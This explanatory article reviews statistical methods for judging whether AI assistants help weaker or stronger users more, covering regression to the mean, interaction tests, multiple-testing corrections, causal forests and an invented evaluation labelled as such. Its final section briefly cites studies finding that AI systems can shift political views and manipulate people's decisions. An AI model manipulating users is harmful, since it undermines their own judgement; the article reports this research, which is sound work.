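Alibaba's lowest-rated agents would probably have improved the next month even without an assistant, because any single score is partly luck. For the same reason, people with very high scores tend to do worse next time. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it makes groups sorted by one score appear to converge when they are scored again.

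Suppose the same people write two essays without AI, the scores are equally spread out both times, and they correlate 0.5. People who scored 10 points above the average on the first essay will average 5 points above it on the second, and people who scored 10 below will average 5 below. The gap between the two groups has halved although nobody's ability changed. If the second essay had been written with an AI that helped everyone equally, the same halving would look like evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger writers.

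This problem can arise when each student writes one essay without AI and one with it, and researchers also use the essay without AI to measure skill. A student who had a bad day when writing without AI then counts as both a weak writer and someone who gained a lot from AI. Changing the order of the essays doesn't help, because the same unlucky score is still used in both calculations.

In an experiment at Chapman University, each student wrote one essay with AI and one without, and the researchers used software to analyse the quality of the writing. They concluded that everyone benefited and that less skilful writers gained more. Forster, Kee and Li (2025) report a final sample of 170 in *Data for the project "From digital divide to equity-enhancing diffusion"*. Because every student used AI for one essay, the results can't show how far the scores of weak and strong writers would have converged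 without it. If the essay without AI was also the measure of skill, some of the convergence is almost certainly regression to the mean. A separate writing test beforehand would avoid using the same score twice.

In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar experiment with children aged 7 to 12. They had two stories from each of 38 children, one made with a paper storyboard and one with an AI system that suggested keywords and drew pictures. Experts rated the stories from 1 to 5. When the researchers sorted the children by the ratings of their storyboard stories, the bottom third gained 0.81 points with AI and the top third lost 0.29.

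Fan and colleagues tried to rule out regression to the mean. They used some experts' ratings to sort the children and other experts' ratings to calculate the gains, and the pattern remained. This removes luck in the ratings, but not the effect of a child having a good or bad day, which changes the story every expert reads. They also found that children whose storyboard stories were one point better had AI stories that were only 0.24 points better on average. They compared this slope with 1, but the slope between two storyboard stories by the same children would probably also be well below 1. They acknowledge that only an independent pretest could fully settle whether regression to the mean explains the pattern.

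### How a control group solves it

A control group that does both tasks without AI shows how much the scores of weaker and stronger performers would converge anyway. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 professionals two writing tasks and offered ChatGPT to a random half between the two. In the control group, people who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.49 points higher on the second, on average. In the ChatGPT group, the difference was only 0.25 points.

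About half of the original gap would have disappeared without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT halved what remained. That second reduction is the real interaction, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it (p = 0.004). Without the control group, a researcher might have concluded that ChatGPT removed three quarters of the gap.

If children's stories were as inconsistent as these professionals' writing, about half of the gap Fan and colleagues measured between their top and bottom thirds would have disappeared even without AI. The children's slope of 0.24 is lower than the professionals' 0.49, but nobody knows what the children's slope would have been without AI.

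When a study has no control group, researchers can use *Oldham's check*, which correlates the change in score with the average of the two scores instead of the first score. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of human movement, explains why this helps. The covariance in the check is half the difference between the variances of the two sets, so it is negative only if the second set is less spread out. Regression to the mean alone leaves the spread unchanged, so it does not make the covariance negative.

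The statistics Fan and colleagues report imply that scores were about 31% less spread out with AI than without it. Oldham's correlation is then about −0.38 (p ≈ 0.02), compared with the −0.73 they found between the storyboard score and the gain. So AI probably made the stories more equal in quality, but less strongly than the original correlation suggested.

If people do many short tasks, researchers can measure skill on some tasks and the gain from AI on others. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, did this with 227 radiologists who judged chest X-rays with and without AI. For each patient, Martin measured a radiologist's ability on all the other patients, so one unlucky diagnosis couldn't both lower the measured ability and raise the apparent gain.

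AI raised average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. In a regression that included both ability and calibration, the gain was 0.69 percentage points smaller for each additional SD of ability (p = 0.005) and 0.49 points larger for each additional SD of calibration (p = 0.026). These results agree with those of Caplin and colleagues, including Martin, on judging people's ages from photographs. The evidence on calibration is less secure because the association was no longer significant with two other measures of calibration.

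Researchers can also calculate whether regression to the mean is large enough to explain a result. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) examines a class in which people suspected that students had used AI. Given the usual luck in exam scores, about 69% of students should have had final scores within ten points of their midterm scores, but only 2 of 59 did. Ordinary luck can't explain that, although a much harder final might.

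### Significant in one group but not in the other

Suppose AI raises scores by 0.25 SD among careful reasoners and by 0.10 SD among everyone else, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second isn't (p = 0.32). The difference between the effects is 0.15 with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14, so it is not significant (p = 0.29). These results therefore don't show that AI helps only careful reasoners.

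This mistake is easy to make even when the groups respond identically. If AI has the same effect on both groups and the study has 80% power in each, the chance that exactly one result is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. Either group can produce the significant result, but it tends to be the larger one, because its estimate is more precise.

Comparing confidence intervals by eye can cause the opposite mistake. Effects of 0.30 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.10, have overlapping 95% intervals, but the difference between them is significant (p = 0.03).

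Testing the interaction itself avoids both mistakes. von Hippel and Schuetze tested it with data from Project STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. Small classes raised kindergarten reading scores by 0.31 SD among black children and 0.15 SD among white children. Many researchers had used separate analyses like these to claim that black children benefited more. The interaction was 0.18 SD with a standard error of 0.11 (p = 0.12), so the data don't establish that the effects differed or that they were equal.

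### Testing many moderators

If a team runs k independent tests of irrelevant moderators at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false interaction, of either sign, is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Every combination of moderator and outcome that the team tried counts as a test, so four moderators and five outcomes make 20. When those tests are related, the chance is usually lower than 64%.

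Researchers can correct for this by raising the p-values. The *Bonferroni* correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The *Holm* correction multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the second smallest by one less than that number, and so on. The *Benjamini-Hochberg* correction multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by a third of it, and so on. In this example, a team has tested five moderators.

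| Moderator | Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Calibration | 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Trust in AI | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Need for cognition | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| Experience with AI | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Four results were significant before correction. One remains significant after Bonferroni, two after Holm and three after Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but Holm has more power, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg instead limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Holm suits a few comparisons that will guide decisions, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits exploratory work whose findings will be tested again.

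### Why so many reported differences are false

von Hippel and Schuetze's paper is a review of how researchers have misled themselves about *heterogeneity*, meaning variation in effects. It draws on earlier replication projects, recalculates some results from education data and makes 18 recommendations. Its most striking evidence comes from four large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the average effects replicated, but only one in five interactions did. A separate review of clinical trials found 117 claims about subgroups in study abstracts. Other researchers had tried to replicate only five, and none of the five held up.

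A failed replication doesn't prove that an interaction was false, since the second study may have been too small to detect it. But von Hippel and Schuetze show why many would be. The share of significant interactions that are false is

0.05F / (0.05F + power × T)

where F and T are the numbers of false and true interactions that researchers test. They cite an estimate that a typical psychology study has only 18% power to detect an interaction of 0.2 SD. If researchers test one false interaction for every true one, 22% of their significant results will be false. If they test five false ones for every true one, the figure is 58%. With 80% power it would be 24%.

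According to the paper's summary, 50% to 89% of significant interactions may be false. This range seems to be a mistake, because the paper earlier gives the same percentages as the chance of at least one false finding in 10 or 20 tests, which is different from the share of significant findings that are false. The formula's estimates are a better guide to that share, though nobody knows how many false interactions researchers test for each true one.

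von Hippel and Schuetze also advise against searching for subgroups when a treatment has no average effect, because effects tend to vary less in such cases. This is good advice for a team that would otherwise try one characteristic after another. It applies less well to AI assistance, where there is a specific reason to expect gains and losses to cancel. Otis and colleagues found little average effect on Kenyan businesses, but they had registered their comparison of weak and strong owners in advance.

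### Pulling noisy estimates towards the average

When a study reports effects for many subgroups, the most extreme estimates usually come from small groups and are partly luck. *Partial pooling* corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the average effect. A simple version keeps a fraction

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

of each estimate's distance from the average, where τ is the SD of the true effects across groups and s is the estimate's standard error.

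Suppose AI's average effect is 0.20 SD and the true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation, τ, of 0.10. A small group with an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.20 has a weight, w, of 0.2 on its own estimate, so its adjusted estimate is 0.28. A larger group with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.05 has w = 0.8, so its adjusted estimate is 0.52. Researchers can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the groups' original estimates.

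The adjustment can be large. von Hippel and Schuetze compared 92 Texas teacher training programmes by how much their teachers raised pupils' reading scores. The programmes' estimated effects ranged from nearly −0.2 to nearly +0.2 SD, and seven differed significantly from the average. But about three quarters of the variation was estimation error, and τ was only 0.02 SD. After partial pooling, the estimates ranged from −0.02 to +0.02 SD. After correcting for 92 tests, no programme differed significantly from the average, although one came close (p = 0.055).

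Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide harm to an unusual group. In the AI example, it would change a small group's estimated loss of 0.30 SD, with a standard error of 0.20, into an estimated gain of 0.10. Researchers should therefore publish the original estimates as well, and treat a possible loss in a small group as a reason to recruit more people from that group. With only two or three groups, τ is hard to estimate, and a single planned interaction with its confidence interval is more informative.

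### Letting a computer search for subgroups

A *causal forest* is a machine-learning method that looks for groups with different effects when researchers have many characteristics and don't know which ones matter. It consists of many decision trees. To grow one tree for an AI experiment, the computer does the following:

1. Take a random part of the sample and divide it into two halves.
2. In the first half, try splitting people by different characteristics and cut-offs, such as a pretest score below 60. Keep the split that makes the estimated effects of AI on its two sides differ most.
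3. Split each side again in the same way, until the groups are small.
4. Place the people from the second half in these groups, and use only them to estimate AI's effect in each group.

The computer repeats this thousands of times with different random samples. To predict AI's effect on a new person, it compares participants who had AI with those who didn't, giving the most weight to those most often grouped with that person.

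Step 4 matters because the computer chose the splits for their large differences, so those differences will usually be smaller in new data. For example, if AI has exactly the same effect on all 1,000 participants in a study and a computer tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing them into equal halves, the best split will typically show a difference in effect of about 0.27 SD between the halves, even though the expected difference in new data is zero.

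Researchers also need held-out data to check the whole forest. They can grow it on half of the participants, use it to predict the effect of AI on each person in the other half, and rank those people by predicted effect. If the forest has found real differences, the measured effect should be larger among people with high predictions than among those with low ones. Repeating this with the halves swapped uses all the data, but it still tests only one population, so a new experiment elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

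Causal forests are most useful in studies with thousands of participants, especially where effects depend on a threshold or a combination of traits. For example, AI might harm only people with little skill and high trust in it, a pattern that a regression with one product term would miss. Causal forests are of little use in a study of 300 people, because the held-out half would estimate the difference in effect between two equal groups with a standard error of about 0.33 SD. They also don't remove the other artefacts. If a test has a ceiling, a forest will still show smaller gains for strong users.

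### What the spread of scores can show

Even a causal forest estimates only averages among similar people, because no method can observe AI's effect on an individual. But comparing how spread out the scores are in the two randomly assigned groups gives some information about how much individual effects vary. If Y₀ is a person's score without AI and Y₁ the score with it, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀, and

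Var(Y₁) = Var(Y₀) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y₀, effect)

If AI had the same effect on everyone, the last two terms would be zero and the spread would be equal in both groups. A clear difference in spread therefore shows that effects vary, at least on the measurement scale used.

If scores are less spread out with AI, the covariance between people's scores without AI and the effect of AI on them must be negative, because the variance of the effect can't be negative. People who would have scored high without AI tended to gain less, or lose more. If the SD is 20 without AI and 15 with it, for example, the SD of individual effects must be between 5 and 35, the difference and the sum of the two SDs. Researchers can narrow this range only by making assumptions or using other information about the participants.

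If scores are more spread out with AI than without it, the effects of AI vary between people, but the covariance between those effects and scores without AI could be positive or negative. An equal spread doesn't prove that the effects are equal. If the SD is 20 in both groups, everyone could have gained the same amount, or the effects could have an SD of 10 and a covariance of −50 with scores without AI, because the variance with AI would then be 400 + 100 − 2 × 50 = 400, the same as without it.

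A negative covariance is also weaker evidence of levelling than it seems, because Y₀ includes luck. If everyone copies the same answer from a chatbot, the people who gain most are those who would have done worst that day, including able people who would have made a careless mistake. A ceiling on scores also reduces the spread. For a single right-or-wrong question, comparing variances adds nothing to comparing the percentages who get it right, because the variance depends only on that percentage.

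Comparisons of spread can also miss large differences between people. Suppose the SD of individual effects were one fifth of the SD of scores without AI, and the effects were unrelated to those scores. Scores with AI would then be only 2% more spread out. In an experiment with 1,000 participants, chance alone typically changes the ratio between the two spreads by about 4.5%.

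## Reporting subgroup results and acting on them

A claim that AI helps one kind of user more than another can affect who gets the tool, so readers need to see every comparison behind the claim and how uncertain each one is. The following invented evaluation shows what a full report looks like.

### A complete report of an invented evaluation

In September 2026, an imaginary team tested version 2.1 of an assistant that helps people judge whether evidence supports a claim. A week beforehand, 1,200 adults took a 40-question test of this skill and answered a questionnaire about need for cognition. A computer then randomly chose half of them to use the assistant on 40 new questions. The assistant gave wrong advice on eight of these questions (20%), chosen at random for each person. A week later, 90% of each group took a third test without AI.

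The team published its plan before collecting data. The plan named prior skill and need for cognition as the only moderators, percentage points as the scale, and cut-offs from a pilot study for dividing people into groups. The team predicted that less skilled people would gain more overall but lose more when the AI was wrong, and that people with a low need for cognition would also lose more from wrong advice.

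The table gives scores in percent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The computer chose at random which questions came with wrong advice, so the no-AI score on all 40 questions is also the comparison for those questions.

| Outcome | Group | People with AI / without | No AI | AI | Effect | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI | Everyone | 600 / 600 | 64 | 76 | +12 (11 to 13) | |
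| | Lower skill | 300 / 300 | 55 | 71 | +16 (14 to 18) | |
| | Higher skill | 300 / 300 | 73 | 81 | +8 (6 to 10) | −8 (−11 to −5) |
| | Lower need for cognition | 300 / 300 | 62 | 75 | +13 (11 to 15) | |
| | Higher need for cognition | 300 / 300 | 66 | 77 | +11 (9 to 13) | −2 (−5 to 1) |
| Accuracy when AI is wrong | Everyone | 600 / 600 | 64 | 48 | −16 (−18 to −14) | |
| | Lower skill | 300 / 300 | 55 | 35 | −20 (−23 to −17) | |
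| | Higher skill | 300 / 300 | 73 | 61 | −12 (−15 to −9) | +8 (4 to 12) |
| | Lower need for cognition | 300 / 300 | 62 | 45 | −17 (−20 to −14) | |
| | Higher need for cognition | 300 / 300 | 66 | 51 | −15 (−18 to −12) | +2 (−2 to 6) |
| Accuracy a week later, no AI | Everyone | 540 / 540 | 63 | 61 | −2 (−3.5 to −0.5) | |
| | Lower skill | 270 / 270 | 54 | 51 | −3 (−5 to −1) | |
| | Higher skill | 270 / 270 | 72 | 71 | −1 (−3 to 1) | +2 (−1 to 5) |
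| | Lower need for cognition | 270 / 270 | 61 | 59 | −2 (−4 to 0) | |
| | Higher need for cognition | 270 / 270 | 65 | 63 | −2 (−4 to 0) | 0 (−3 to 3) |

The first two gap changes for skill remain significant after a Holm correction for six tests. When the team used full pretest scores instead of splitting users into two groups, the gain in accuracy with AI was 5 points smaller for each additional standard deviation (SD) of skill.

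The team also examined nine characteristics that were not in its plan. On the last test, AI lowered scores by 4 points more among people over 50 than among younger people (p = 0.03). The report labels this result exploratory because, with nine comparisons, one could easily be significant by chance.

These are some sentences that a press release might contain:

| Sentence | Does the evidence support it? |
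|---|---|
| "With an assistant that was right 80% of the time, less skilled people gained more than skilled people." | Yes. |
| "Wrong advice did more harm to less skilled people." | Yes. They lost 8 points more. |
| "AI left less skilled people worse at reasoning alone, but not skilled people." | No. Only the first group's loss is significant, but the difference between the groups could be zero. |
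| "AI makes reasoning more equal." | No. The gap narrowed while people had the assistant, and may have grown afterwards. |
| "Need for cognition makes no difference." | No. When the AI was wrong, the gap could have grown by as much as 6 points. |
| "People over 50 should avoid the assistant." | No. This needs a new study. |

### What every report should contain

- The moderators, how and when the researchers measured them, the expected direction of each interaction and the main scale, with a link to the dated plan.
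- Every subgroup the researchers tested, including those that showed nothing, with group sizes, scores in both conditions and an interval for each gap change.
- Exploratory results in a separate place, with the number of comparisons tried.
- The exact AI model, its instructions and the dates of the study.
- How often the AI was wrong, whether the researchers planted the errors, and scores when it was right and when it was wrong.
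- Data that other teams can pool.

Summaries of a study can easily omit the AI's error rate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and almost twice as confident. A reader who saw only those results might conclude that AI usually makes people much less accurate.

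When teams pool studies, they can also mistake differences between the studies for differences between users. Suppose students gain 5 points from AI in one study, and job seekers with less education gain 15 in another. Education might explain the difference, but so might a newer model in the second study. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* describes a review of pooled medical analyses published between 2011 and 2014. Most of those that explained their methods well enough to judge did not separate differences within trials from differences between them. Teams can avoid this by estimating the interaction within each study and then averaging the estimates. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends keeping scores continuous, because studies that use different cut-offs are hard to combine.

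### What medical researchers ask of a subgroup claim

In the first large trial of aspirin for people who had had a brief, stroke-like attack, the drug appeared to prevent strokes in men but not in women. For years, many doctors withheld aspirin from women with similar conditions, but later studies did not confirm the difference. This example comes from the manual for the *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, a tool for judging whether a subgroup difference is real (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020).

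ICEMAN applies only to moderators that the treatment could not have changed. Its five questions for randomised trials are all useful for studying AI assistance.

| Question | Most credible answer | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | Yes, in a plan written beforehand | Unchanged |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | Yes, such as a significant result in a related trial | Results with older models count for less |
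| Is chance an unlikely explanation? | The interaction has a p-value of 0.005 or less | Unchanged |
| Did they test few moderators? | Three or fewer, or they corrected for the number | Count outcomes too |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They used the full range of scores | Unchanged |

The answers lead to a rating of very low, low, moderate or high credibility. When the rating is low or very low, the manual advises using the average effect for everyone. A small p-value alone isn't enough for a high rating. Tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, prevented deaths when injured patients received it within three hours but seemed to increase deaths when given later. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the manual rates the claim as moderately credible, partly because little earlier evidence supported it.

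In the invented evaluation, the two significant results for skill would rate high if earlier experiments had found effects in the same direction, while the result for people over 50 would rate very low. In a real experiment in Kenya, an AI adviser harmed weak business owners and may have helped strong ones. That result would probably rate moderate at most, because its interaction had a corrected p-value of 0.02 and earlier workplace experiments had mostly found that AI narrowed gaps between weaker and stronger workers.

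ICEMAN's thresholds are partly arbitrary, as Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. They also doubt that anyone will have enough data to check the ratings against replications, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup results. The tool rates only claims that a difference exists, so a low rating is not evidence that a treatment is equally safe for everyone.

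A difference between subgroups can be real but too small to affect any decision. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) calls a difference clinically important if it could move some patients across the threshold for treatment. This standard applies directly to AI, as does the paper's advice to judge benefits in absolute terms and to choose characteristics that clinics routinely record.

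Their main method needs more caution when applied to AI assistance. It predicts each patient's risk from several characteristics at once, then compares the treatment's effect at different levels of risk. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks does more for patients at high risk, because they have more heart attacks to prevent. Researchers could similarly predict each person's score without AI and compare AI's effect across predicted scores. But an assistant also adds errors, and users differ in how many of those they catch, so it doesn't reduce everyone's errors by the same share.

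Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, applied both sets of criteria to 65 reports that had cited the PATH Statement. They judged that 24 had found differences both credible and large enough to affect treatment. That share is weak evidence about treatments in general, since the researchers behind these reports had chosen to look for differences, and Kent helped to write both the statement and the review. The results for models that search directly for differences in effect are more useful. Of 31 reports that claimed to have found differences with such models, Selby and colleagues considered only ten credible, and nine of those ten had tested their predictions on other patients. Two teams that analysed the same trial of a blood thinner disagreed about whether the drug's effect varied.

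### When to give people different assistants

Credible subgroup results justify different assistants only under three conditions.

First, the best choice must change within the range of actual users. In the invented evaluation, AI raised accuracy by 12 points for someone of average skill, and by 5 points less for each SD of skill above average. The gain would therefore disappear at 2.4 SDs above average, and fewer than 1% of people score that high. So there is no reason to withhold the assistant from skilled people in general, although an employer would still need to weigh the 12 points gained with AI against the 2 points lost a week later.

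The choice between two assistants should depend on the user only if one works better for some users and the other works better for the rest, even if both are better than no assistant. Selby and colleagues describe a model for choosing between two diabetes drugs. In a separate group of 18,741 patients, it predicted better blood sugar control with one drug for 87% and with the other for 13%. To make similar predictions about an assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one or the other.

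Second, whoever assigns the assistants must be able to measure the moderator. A school can give a short test, but a company is unlikely to get honest answers to a questionnaire if customers know that some answers will lock them out of a feature.

Third, the gain must exceed the cost of putting people in the wrong group. Suppose an assistant adds g points for a share s of users and takes l points from the rest. A test places a fraction q of each group correctly and costs each user the equivalent of c points in time and trouble. Compared with giving everyone the assistant, using the test changes the average score by

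(1 − s) × l × q − s × g × (1 − q) − c

The first term is the harm avoided, and the second is the benefit lost by people whom the test wrongly excludes. For the imaginary assistant A, which adds 10 points for careful reasoners and subtracts 5 for everyone else, the result is 7.5q − 5 − c. Even if c is zero, the test has to place more than two thirds of people correctly for the result to be positive.

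Suppose every careful reasoner gets 70% of such questions right in the long run and everyone else gets 50%. A ten-question test that classifies anyone scoring at least 60% as careful would correctly classify about 85% of careful reasoners and 62% of everyone else. If q is set separately for each group, the formula gives a gain of about 0.8 points before costs. A 40-question test with the same cut-off would correctly classify about 94% and 87%, for a gain of about 1.8 points. Real groups overlap in ability, so real tests would classify people less accurately. If an assistant's average effect is negative, the gain should be measured against giving it to nobody.

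### Objections to sorting users

Sorting people by how well they reason could stigmatise them or be used to disguise discrimination. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a research organisation, notes that language models already adjust to what they infer about users, and that some show prejudice based on dialect. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

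This is a good reason to prefer one assistant that works for everyone, and to sort people only by a test of the task itself. Users should also see their result, be able to retake the test and be free to choose the other version. But if nobody measures differences between users, designers have to guess who needs protection, and they may guess wrong. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students. Among those who trusted and routinely used AI, the students who were most confident with computers and keenest on technology were more likely to report less reflection and critical thinking. The survey is correlational and relies on students' own reports, but it does not support the assumption that confident users need no protection.

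Privacy is a more serious problem, because a record of who accepts bad advice would be useful to anyone trying to mislead those people. An app could run the test on the user's device and keep only the resulting setting. Researchers can often publish summary figures instead of individual records and still allow results to be pooled, though other teams then can't try a different analysis.

Results also go out of date when the model changes. A report stays useful longer if it gives separate scores for right and wrong advice, because readers can then estimate the gains at a new accuracy. In the invented evaluation, less skilled people scored 80% when the AI was right and 35% when it was wrong, while skilled people scored 86% and 61%. If a new version were right 95% of the time, the gains would rise from 16 and 8 points to about 23 and 12, assuming people relied on it just as much. Because that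 assumption may not hold, a company that assigns different assistants to different groups should repeat the test on a smaller sample after each major update, and stop doing so if the difference between the groups has gone.

### What developers and government institutes report

Some AI developers have published results by kind of user. In the clearest example, a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and Fab AI, students who already knew more mathematics gained more from an AI tutor. Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft Research also looked for differences by thinking style, but had too few participants for a clear answer.

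Much larger experiments have measured persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes three in which people talked to one of 19 language models. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The main outcome was how far people's political attitudes moved, which doesn't show whether they reasoned well. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's work, the speaker says that an argument's effect depends on who the user is and what they already thought. With samples this large, researchers could measure such differences precisely if they tested reasoning beforehand.

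Google DeepMind studied AI manipulation in 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepMind Proved AI Can Manipulate You. Now What?* (2026). SuanNi's *Can AI Subtly Manipulate Your Decisions?* reports that the effects varied by region and task. However, a user's region is a poor guide to how that user reasons.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reasoning. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception by an AI. One form of help showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Average accuracy was about the same with this help (61.7%) as without it (62.5%). But people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on the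 rest.

Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the fall. Their accuracy figures also combine three people's answers by vote, so readers can't tell from them whether skilled and unskilled raters responded differently. The team could find out by sorting raters by their accuracy on a separate set of questions without AI, then comparing the groups' individual judgements.
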